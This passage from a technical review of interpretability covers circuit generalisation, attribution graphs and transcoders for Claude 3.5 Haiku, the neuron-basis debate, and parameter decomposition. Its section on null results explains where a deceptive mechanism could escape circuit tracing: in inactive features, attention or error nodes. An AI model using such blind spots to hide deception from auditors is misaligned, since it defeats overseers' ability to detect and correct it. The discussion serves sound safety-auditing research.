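The earlier experiments used small, old networks, but newer studies find the same distinction. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. For the indirect-object task, GPT-2's circuits fall into groups according to the order of the names, and the same heads receive different signals in different groups. In a multilingual version of the task, networks reuse components across languages, but the signals between those components are often specific to one language. A list of heads from English prompts would therefore apply fairly well to other languages, but a description of what the heads respond to might not.

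Simplified models that look specific to one kind of data can also work on others. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open language models, for the task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which looked like specialisation, but each worked on the other kinds of token too. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two mechanisms, which makes it less likely that they missed one in the Pythia models.

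Makou and colleagues also show that a circuit's apparent accuracy depends heavily on how it is tested. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Overlap between two circuits therefore does not reliably show whether they compute the same thing, and it is safer to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

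Transfer of this kind can work in only one direction. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for problems with three operands also covers problems with two, but the circuit for two does not cover three. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and finds that activations from more complex sentence templates work when inserted into the simplest one, but not the reverse. Both results, like those for the short bracket strings, suggest fitting an explanation on the more demanding inputs. The agreement circuit otherwise transfers well. Swapping its activations moved the model's preference 82% of the way to the expected value with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. The circuit stopped working when an adverb followed the distracting noun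 between subject and verb, a change that few people would have expected to matter.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers what would justify expecting an explanation to hold on new inputs before testing it there. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal claim. The lowest rung is the claim that an activation occurs together with a behaviour. The middle rung is the claim that changing the activation changes the behaviour, on average, over the prompts tested. The top rung is the claim that changing it would have altered the output for one particular prompt. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Even on the right rung, several explanations may fit the evidence equally well but predict different behaviour on new inputs, as the two accounts of the repeated names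 do.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They classified claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure partly reflects word choice. It also includes cases where researchers tested one distribution but described the finding as if it held more widely.

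There is a pragmatic alternative, which Neel Nanda and colleagues put forward in 2025: choose tasks that stand in for the real goal, and judge methods by whether they succeed there. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if whatever the method found also matters outside that task. That is true, but researchers can often check it by testing on new data, without first proving that only one explanation fits. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends such tests and asks that an explanation predict when a model will generalise and when it will fail. (Whether an explanation also holds for another network is a separate question, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) takes up.)

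Joshi and colleagues accept that broad testing does some of what is needed. Their framework is meant to also forecast which changes in the data will break an explanation, but they leave checking such forecasts in advance to future work. Enouen and Galhotra's work on binding comes closest to what Joshi and colleagues are asking for. They started from how networks encode word order and correctly predicted which design would confuse similar labels in long texts.

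## Replacement models of large language models: exact for one prompt

Most of the simplified models so far began with a task a researcher had chosen, such as matching brackets or adding three numbers. A production language model handles too many tasks for anyone to write a hypothesis about each. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method that doesn't need one. Researchers train a more readable substitute for part of a network and use it to diagram how the network arrived at its next token on a given prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The simplified model behind each diagram reproduces the network exactly, but only on that diagram's prompt.

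### Why researchers replaced the neurons

Many neurons in the MLP layers respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to use as the units of such a diagram, although they are the obvious choice. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, reading along its direction gives 1. Reading along either of the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When the first two concepts occur together, their readings drop to 0.5 each. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but each neuron helps represent at least two of them.

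Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this by giving each concept its own feature. Tracing how one feature affects the next remains hard, because a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with transcoders, which take the input of an MLP layer and predict the layer's output using a few active features in between. Because the transcoder replaces the layer's whole calculation, a researcher can follow the effect of one feature on another without going through the original neurons.

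Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, then

features(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

predicted MLP output(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) × features(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) × features(ℓ)

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for an open model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

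Letting features write to many layers shortens the diagram, because networks often amplify the same information across several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the network does this too, the shorter diagram omits part of its mechanism. Some critics object more broadly that transcoders have the wrong functional form for the layers they replace.

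### Building a model for one prompt

With the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, the result is a replacement model that runs on any text. Its errors build up from layer to layer, though, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original network on the prompt, record how much attention each position pays to the others, and hold those attention patterns fixed.
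2. Hold the denominators in the normalisation steps fixed too. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear.
3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.
4. Calculate how much each token, feature and error node contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
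5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

The direct contribution of feature s to feature t is

edge(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

where the weight w adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed patterns. The edges coming into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. If three features contribute 3, 2 and −1, and an error node contributes 0.5, the input is 4.5.

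These nodes and edges form an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges, which reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

On its own prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output scores as the network. Step 3 guarantees this however poor the transcoder is, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Suppose a layer computes x², and the prompt gives it x = 3. Here are three possible substitutes:

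| Substitute | Error node | Result at x = 3 | Result at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x − 10 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| No features at all | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 − x | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| The layer itself, x² | – | 9 | 16 |

All three are exact at x = 3. The one with no features matches the network without explaining anything, like the trivial model for adding three numbers. The last needs no correction, but its output moves in the wrong direction when the input changes. So neither an exact match nor a small error node shows that a substitute works the way the network does. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness, and measure it by whether the substitute and the network respond alike when someone changes their activations.

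### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest example, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues could check which of them activate each feature. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph contains parallel paths, the two main ones being:

| Path | What it reads from the numbers | Lookup step | What it finds about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
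| Rough size | Near 36, near 60 | "Near 36 plus near 60" | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. Another path estimates the sum with medium precision.

The lookup step is there because a single feature can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds a contribution from the first number, g, to one from the second, h, and is active if the total passes its threshold. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so that g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) are both above the threshold. Together, g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4) add up to the same amount as those two totals, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and can't mean "the sum is 5". This limit applies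 to the transcoder's features whatever the network does, so the lookup step needs a test on the network itself.

In each of these tests, the researchers reversed a group of features by setting it to the negative of its normal value, and let the network finish with its attention patterns held fixed. Reversing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the rough-size path and left the last-digit path alone. When the researchers reversed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, Haiku's answers spread over a range of about five numbers.

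These results support the claim that separate paths carry the size and the last digit, but they leave the arithmetic within the last-digit path less clear. An answer of 98 would make sense if the network had added the 9 to itself, but then reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92 instead of the observed 91.

The tests are also weaker than interchange interventions in some ways. They set features to negative values, which never occur in normal operation, whereas an interchange intervention inserts values from a real input. Some of the agreement between the tests and the graph is also automatic. With attention fixed, reversing a feature will almost certainly change the features it feeds directly, because the test uses the same linear weights as the graph. The informative results are the effects further down the chain and on the answer, and for those the researchers typically tried several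 ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

A swap in a different setting provides better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 plus 9" feature is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Haiku's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the account predicts.

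They also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not what the graph shows.

### How much of the network the graphs capture

The full replacement model, without error nodes, is a harder test of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But the 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

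Local models always match the original model on their prompt. Two scores measure how much of a local model's graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. Paths that start at an error node but pass through features therefore get partial credit. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. With a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or 0.78.

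In one example graph, the research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores are 0.37 and 0.78. The replacement score falls much further because it penalises long chains, in which each extra step adds another error node. Pruning also lowers the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, so a graph small enough to read easily can leave out much of the calculation.

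Both scores describe the substitute when nothing in it is changed. To test whether it responds to changes as the network does, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same change to the local replacement model and to the network. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A claim that one feature affects another in a nearby layer is therefore more trustworthy than an account of effects across the whole network.

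Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

### What fixed attention leaves out

The graphs include the information that attention heads move between positions, but they can't explain why a head attends where it does, because the method fixes the attention patterns before tracing. For some prompts, this is what needs explaining. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a network predicts "Sally" because an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. Haiku's graph, however, shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads to the later one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this case.

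The gap matters more in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on the text of option B, but it doesn't show how the network identified B as correct. The researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers and confirmed through interventions that these matter, but their explanation of how the features direct attention is partly conjecture. The same problem would arise with a question such as who filled the cup in a list of ten sentences, because the answer depends on where the network attends.

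One remedy is to replace attention as well. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) does this in a small experiment on GPT-2, training separate transcoders for the queries and keys that determine each attention pattern, the information that the heads move, and the MLP layers. But explanations of attention quickly get complicated, because each one involves pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to.

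### From one prompt to many

Each graph has its own error nodes and attention patterns, so pooling graphs isn't enough to give a general account. The features may also differ between graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. The transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features, and larger transcoders split such features further. So two graphs can look different even when the network does the same thing on both prompts.

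A more direct approach is to read the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. This can produce large weights, called interference weights, between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by counting a connection more heavily when its two features are often active together. The remaining connections are easier to interpret, but the filter also discards connections through which one feature always switches another off.

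Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph shows only active features. The researchers found the suppression by comparing this prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name.

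Addition is again the exception. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most of the fixed connections made sense, and they formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Restricting the analysis to a narrow domain whose inputs can all be listed removes most of the interference. Researchers are still working out which weights are interference in wider domains. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the problem in a one-layer transformer, scoring each weight by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps.

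### Neurons in disguise

The case for transcoders depends on neurons being poor units of analysis, a claim that several studies challenged in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits directly between MLP neurons and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of unit in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons at each token, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero. The remaining neurons were a poor substitute for the full MLP until one linear map was trained to correct their output. The corrected neurons predicted the network's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. So some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction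 without affecting behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match those probabilities, while transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction.

They also found that many transcoder features closely copy a single neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these "neuron features" were a minority of all features but produced about half of the activity in late layers. In the Gemma family, their share of late-layer activity rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

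Neuron features are also much more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points. When the transcoders had about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features (94%) had a close match in another run, compared with about 2,200 of the other 24,000 (9%). A feature that disappears when someone retrains the transcoder could still correspond to a real concept, but it is doubtful whether it is part of the network's mechanism.

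Transcoders do better than neurons on specific concepts. When the researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons in ordinary networks. Neurons reached 20.1% in a version of Gemma 4 that divides its MLP layers into many specialised parts and so has far more neurons. Neuron features are also rare in early layers, where neurons may respond to a wider mix of concepts.

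Researchers at Anthropic's fellowship programme then re-examined the original objections to neurons. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

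In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When the study removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). In the same post, testingthewaters notes that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. Average loss on ordinary text is little evidence about such situations, because the weak activations could matter on a few rare prompts.

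Superposition may also occur in one part of a network and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greater. If so, neurons would be good units, but there would still be interference in the weights between them.

Using neurons avoids the risk that a learned feature is an artefact of training the transcoder, since neurons are certainly part of the network. But a graph of the 50 strongest neurons per token omits the other neurons, and tracing it with fixed attention patterns does not explain attention.

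### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a developer traces many prompts and finds no sign of deception. Barez, Wu and colleagues discuss this case in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026. They treat it as a question of proxy fidelity, meaning whether a substitute has learned the network's own mechanisms or merely reproduces its behaviour. They argue that a mechanism missing from the substitute may still exist in the network.

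The deception could depend on a feature being inactive, or take place in attention or in the error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why Haiku refused. Like other simplified models, transcoders tend to fit unusual inputs worst, and those are often the inputs that matter in a safety audit. The researcher could also see the right feature and misread it. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 plus 9" lookup feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because they had only seen text on which it was active.

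Haiku's poems show that a missing feature can be hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a line that ends in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" are active at the preceding line break. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Haiku plans rhymes, because the intervention changed the real network. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The graphs don't show whether Haiku didn't plan ahead in the others or the transcoder lacks features for the planned words.

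Finding no dangerous mechanism in a model is weak evidence of safety if the search would often miss one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has such a mechanism. If the search would detect it 25% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 0.075 / 0.975, or 7.7%. If the search would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. Nobody knows the true detection rate for circuit tracing, but Lindsey and colleagues expect that finding nothing would be only modest evidence against danger. Tracing more prompts helps only if the misses are independent. If the mechanism works through attention, every graph will miss it for the same reason.

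A clean result does support a narrower claim, for example that no feature above a stated level of influence had a given role on these prompts. Barez and colleagues recommend wording findings this way and reporting how much of the computation the search covered. They also suggest treating the substitute as a high-level model of the network, testing it with interchange interventions, and even training it to pass such tests. That would address differences in mechanism directly, but not the parts of the network that the substitute doesn't cover.

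*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its main focus over the previous year from fully decomposing networks into interpretable parts to work that could help safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring a model's activations for misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

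## Splitting a language model's weights into simple parts

A transcoder imitates part of a network with its own units, so it can work differently from the part it imitates. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by working on the weights directly. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. It rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces and estimates which pieces matter on each input.

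### The argument from functional form

Bushnaq and colleagues object to the functional form of transcoders, meaning the kind of formula a model is made of. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it replaces, often with a different non-linear function, so it can carry out calculations that the original layer can't. Training rewards it for matching the layer's outputs, however it computes them. To choose a substitute that works the same way as the layer, a researcher would already need a fairly clear idea of the form of the network's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues see the splitting of features in larger transcoders as an example of what goes wrong when the substitute works differently.

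Transcoders also have practical drawbacks. Someone who understands one still doesn't know which of the network's weights to change to get a certain effect, and can't easily predict how the network will behave on other kinds of data.

VPD's pieces are just the network's existing weights expressed in different coordinates. Switching any of them on or off gives another set of weights for the same architecture, so the method requires no assumption about what form the computation takes. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes this as explaining computation "in the model's own terms".

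### Rank-one pieces

VPD splits each table of weights, or weight matrix, into rank-one pieces, which have a read direction and a write direction. A piece takes the dot product of the input with its read direction, which gives a single number, and outputs its write direction multiplied by that number. Here are two pieces of a small matrix:

| Piece | Reads along | Writes along | Rows of its matrix |
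|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) and (0, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (1, −1) |

Together they make the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). On the input (3, 3), B computes 3 − 3 = 0, so removing it would not change the layer's output. On (3, 1), B computes 3 − 1 = 2, so removing it would change the output.

The same matrix can be split in infinitely many other ways, and VPD allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method needs further conditions to choose a split. Its two predecessors, both from 2025, used similar conditions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used pieces that were each as large as the whole network, which took too much memory for anything but toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced rank-one pieces and tested them by removing them at random.

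Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the ones specific to a player's name made GPT-2 much less likely to name that player's sport and had little effect on its recall of other facts. But they warn that when the data uses so little of the network, the unused pieces can take on computation that the original network never performed.

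### Surviving the worst removal

VPD trains a second network, the importance predictor, along with the pieces. At each token it gives every piece a score g between 0 and 1. A piece with a score of 1 has to stay. A piece with a score of 0 should be removable, fully or partly, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. To test this, VPD multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. An important piece therefore stays at full strength, and an unimportant one can have any strength from 0 to 1.

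In simplified form, training minimises

loss = ½ × error under random removal + ½ × error under the worst removal found + a × number of pieces that matter + b × surcharge on pieces that matter often + c × gap between the sum of the pieces and the original weights

The error is the KL divergence between the network's next-token probabilities with and without the removals. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The constants a, b and c set the balance between the terms. Any difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts becomes an extra matrix, which always counts as unimportant, so the total equals the original weights exactly.

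The extra penalty discourages pieces that combine two unrelated jobs. It is roughly the number of tokens on which a piece matters times the base-2 logarithm of that number. A piece that matters on 512 tokens adds about 512 × 9 = 4,608 to the penalty, while two pieces that matter on 256 tokens each add about 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096 in total. Splitting a piece therefore lowers the penalty if its two jobs occur on different tokens.

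An invented example shows why random removal is not enough. Suppose the correct token leads the runner-up by 9 points. Piece A adds 10 to the lead, piece B subtracts 10, and the predictor has marked both unimportant.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Lead of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Removing both pieces leaves the lead unchanged, so a test that removes all unimportant pieces together doesn't reveal the mistake. Random strengths change the answer only when B's strength exceeds A's by more than 0.9, which happens in one draw in 200. An adversary that adjusts the strengths to increase the error will move them towards the last row and expose the mistake. Training then has to mark both pieces as important or find pieces that don't cancel. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, worst-case removals could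 make the network's predictions worse than random guesses.

An adversary that could choose different strengths for each text would be too strict a test. Suppose 1,000 inactive pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a score, at random. Their total is usually within about 0.3 of zero, but an adversary that kept only the positive ones would raise the score by about 5. We would learn little about the network from this, because the adversary would have tuned its choice to the noise on one text. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts.

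### Ten thousand pieces, about 200 per token

The test model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed for up to 38,912 pieces, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 pieces matter at each token.

| Which pieces are on | Prediction loss | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
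|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The important pieces alone predict text about as well as the original network did 12% of the way through its training. Removals do more damage when an adversary searches for the worst ones, with an error of 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For comparison, deleting all the decomposed matrices gives an error of about 67. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal, but a short search doesn't find them.

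In the paper's main comparison, VPD reproduces the network's MLP layers better than transcoders do at the same sparsity, however one counts active units. But VPD trains on the network's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. The best transcoders did better than VPD, but only under the conditions of their training. The figures below are increases in prediction loss after replacing all four MLP layers:

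| Method | Same conditions as in training | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original network's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors from earlier layers | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

These transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, or for their absence. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less brittle, with increases of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place. The comparison supports the argument from functional form, since only the method that keeps the original architecture has an accuracy that doesn't depend on the test conditions.

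To measure interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages on which a piece mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD pieces as with the features of ordinary transcoders, if importance scores below 0.1 counted as zero. VPD also avoided feature splitting. With room for eight times as many pieces, it still used 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available.

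But the pieces vary from one training run to the next. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece's write direction with the closest one from another run, the average similarity was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. For whole pieces, which combine a read and a write direction, it was 0.28. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a decomposition can describe the real weights without being the only correct list of the network's parts.

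### A princess, a prince and an angle bracket

VPD applies to attention as well as to the MLP layers. After VPD splits the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, so researchers can ask which pairs direct attention to a given token. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed do not answer this question. In the test model's second layer, a single query piece and a single key piece direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduces attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece has little effect.

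Given "The princess lost", the network predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces needed for this prediction, once with an adversary and once without:

| Pieces kept | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Worst removal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (search with an adversary) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 (search without one) | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

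Four of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour object pronouns. On their own, the six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the full network does. The original circuit for repeated names in GPT-2 was also overconfident. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these pieces are enough to produce "her" but leave out the parts that suppress competing words. They suspect that many published circuits have the same problem.

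The drop to 0.0005 may overstate the effect, because with only one prompt the adversary can fit its choices to that prompt's noise. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to limit this by letting the adversary adjust only pieces that mattered somewhere on the prompt.

A second case study provides better evidence. After "< u , v", the network predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the real network, the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same pieces from the explanation, a graph of 158 pieces. With everything outside the graph switched off, the probability stayed at about 1.000, which wrongly suggested that the pieces didn't matter. With adversarial removal, it fell to 0.021, close to the real network's 0.015.

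The graph suggests that attention in the second layer brings information about "<" to "v", which helps the third layer search for an opening bracket. Two MLP pieces then raise the probability of ">" specifically. Without them, that probability is 0.046, and the network predicts other closing symbols instead.

### Editing by hand

If the pieces are parts of the network, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the third layer that is active on the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", and the network then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

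Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did. They say they picked this task because a few pieces seemed to handle emoticons and nothing else.

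A follow-up on the same decomposition, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, tried to remove the model's ability to predict German by rescaling a single piece labelled as German. This needed about four German tokens of training data, not counting the German text used to find and label the piece, while LoRA needed 32. The training was set up to preserve only English, and LoRA damaged French and Spanish along with German. Rescaling the one piece left French and Spanish nearly intact but damaged Italian. A closer look showed that the piece wasn't purely German, so its label was a simplified model that didn't hold on Italian text.

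### Counting bits

VPD belongs to a tradition that judges explanations by their description length. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write this as

description length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

Suppose an explanation has to cover 1,024 yes-or-no cases. Naming one case takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a rule takes 50 bits to state and gets 20 cases wrong, naming those cases adds 200 bits, for a total of 250. This is shorter than a perfect rule that takes 300 bits, or a list of all the answers, which takes 1,024. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that meets it, since a researcher has the network and can measure the explanation's errors exactly.

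Bushnaq and colleagues count bits explicitly when they group pieces that work together, possibly from different matrices. Each time a group matters, they charge for naming it and for each piece in it. Take two pieces that each matter on 100 tokens, with 10 bits to name a group and 2 bits for each piece:

| When the two pieces matter | Kept separate | Merged into one group |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same tokens | 200 × (10 + 2) = 2,400 bits | 100 × (10 + 4) = 1,400 bits |
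| On the same token 20 times | 200 × (10 + 2) = 2,400 bits | 180 × (10 + 4) = 2,520 bits |

Merging saves bits in the first case but not in the second, where the group would often include a piece that isn't needed.

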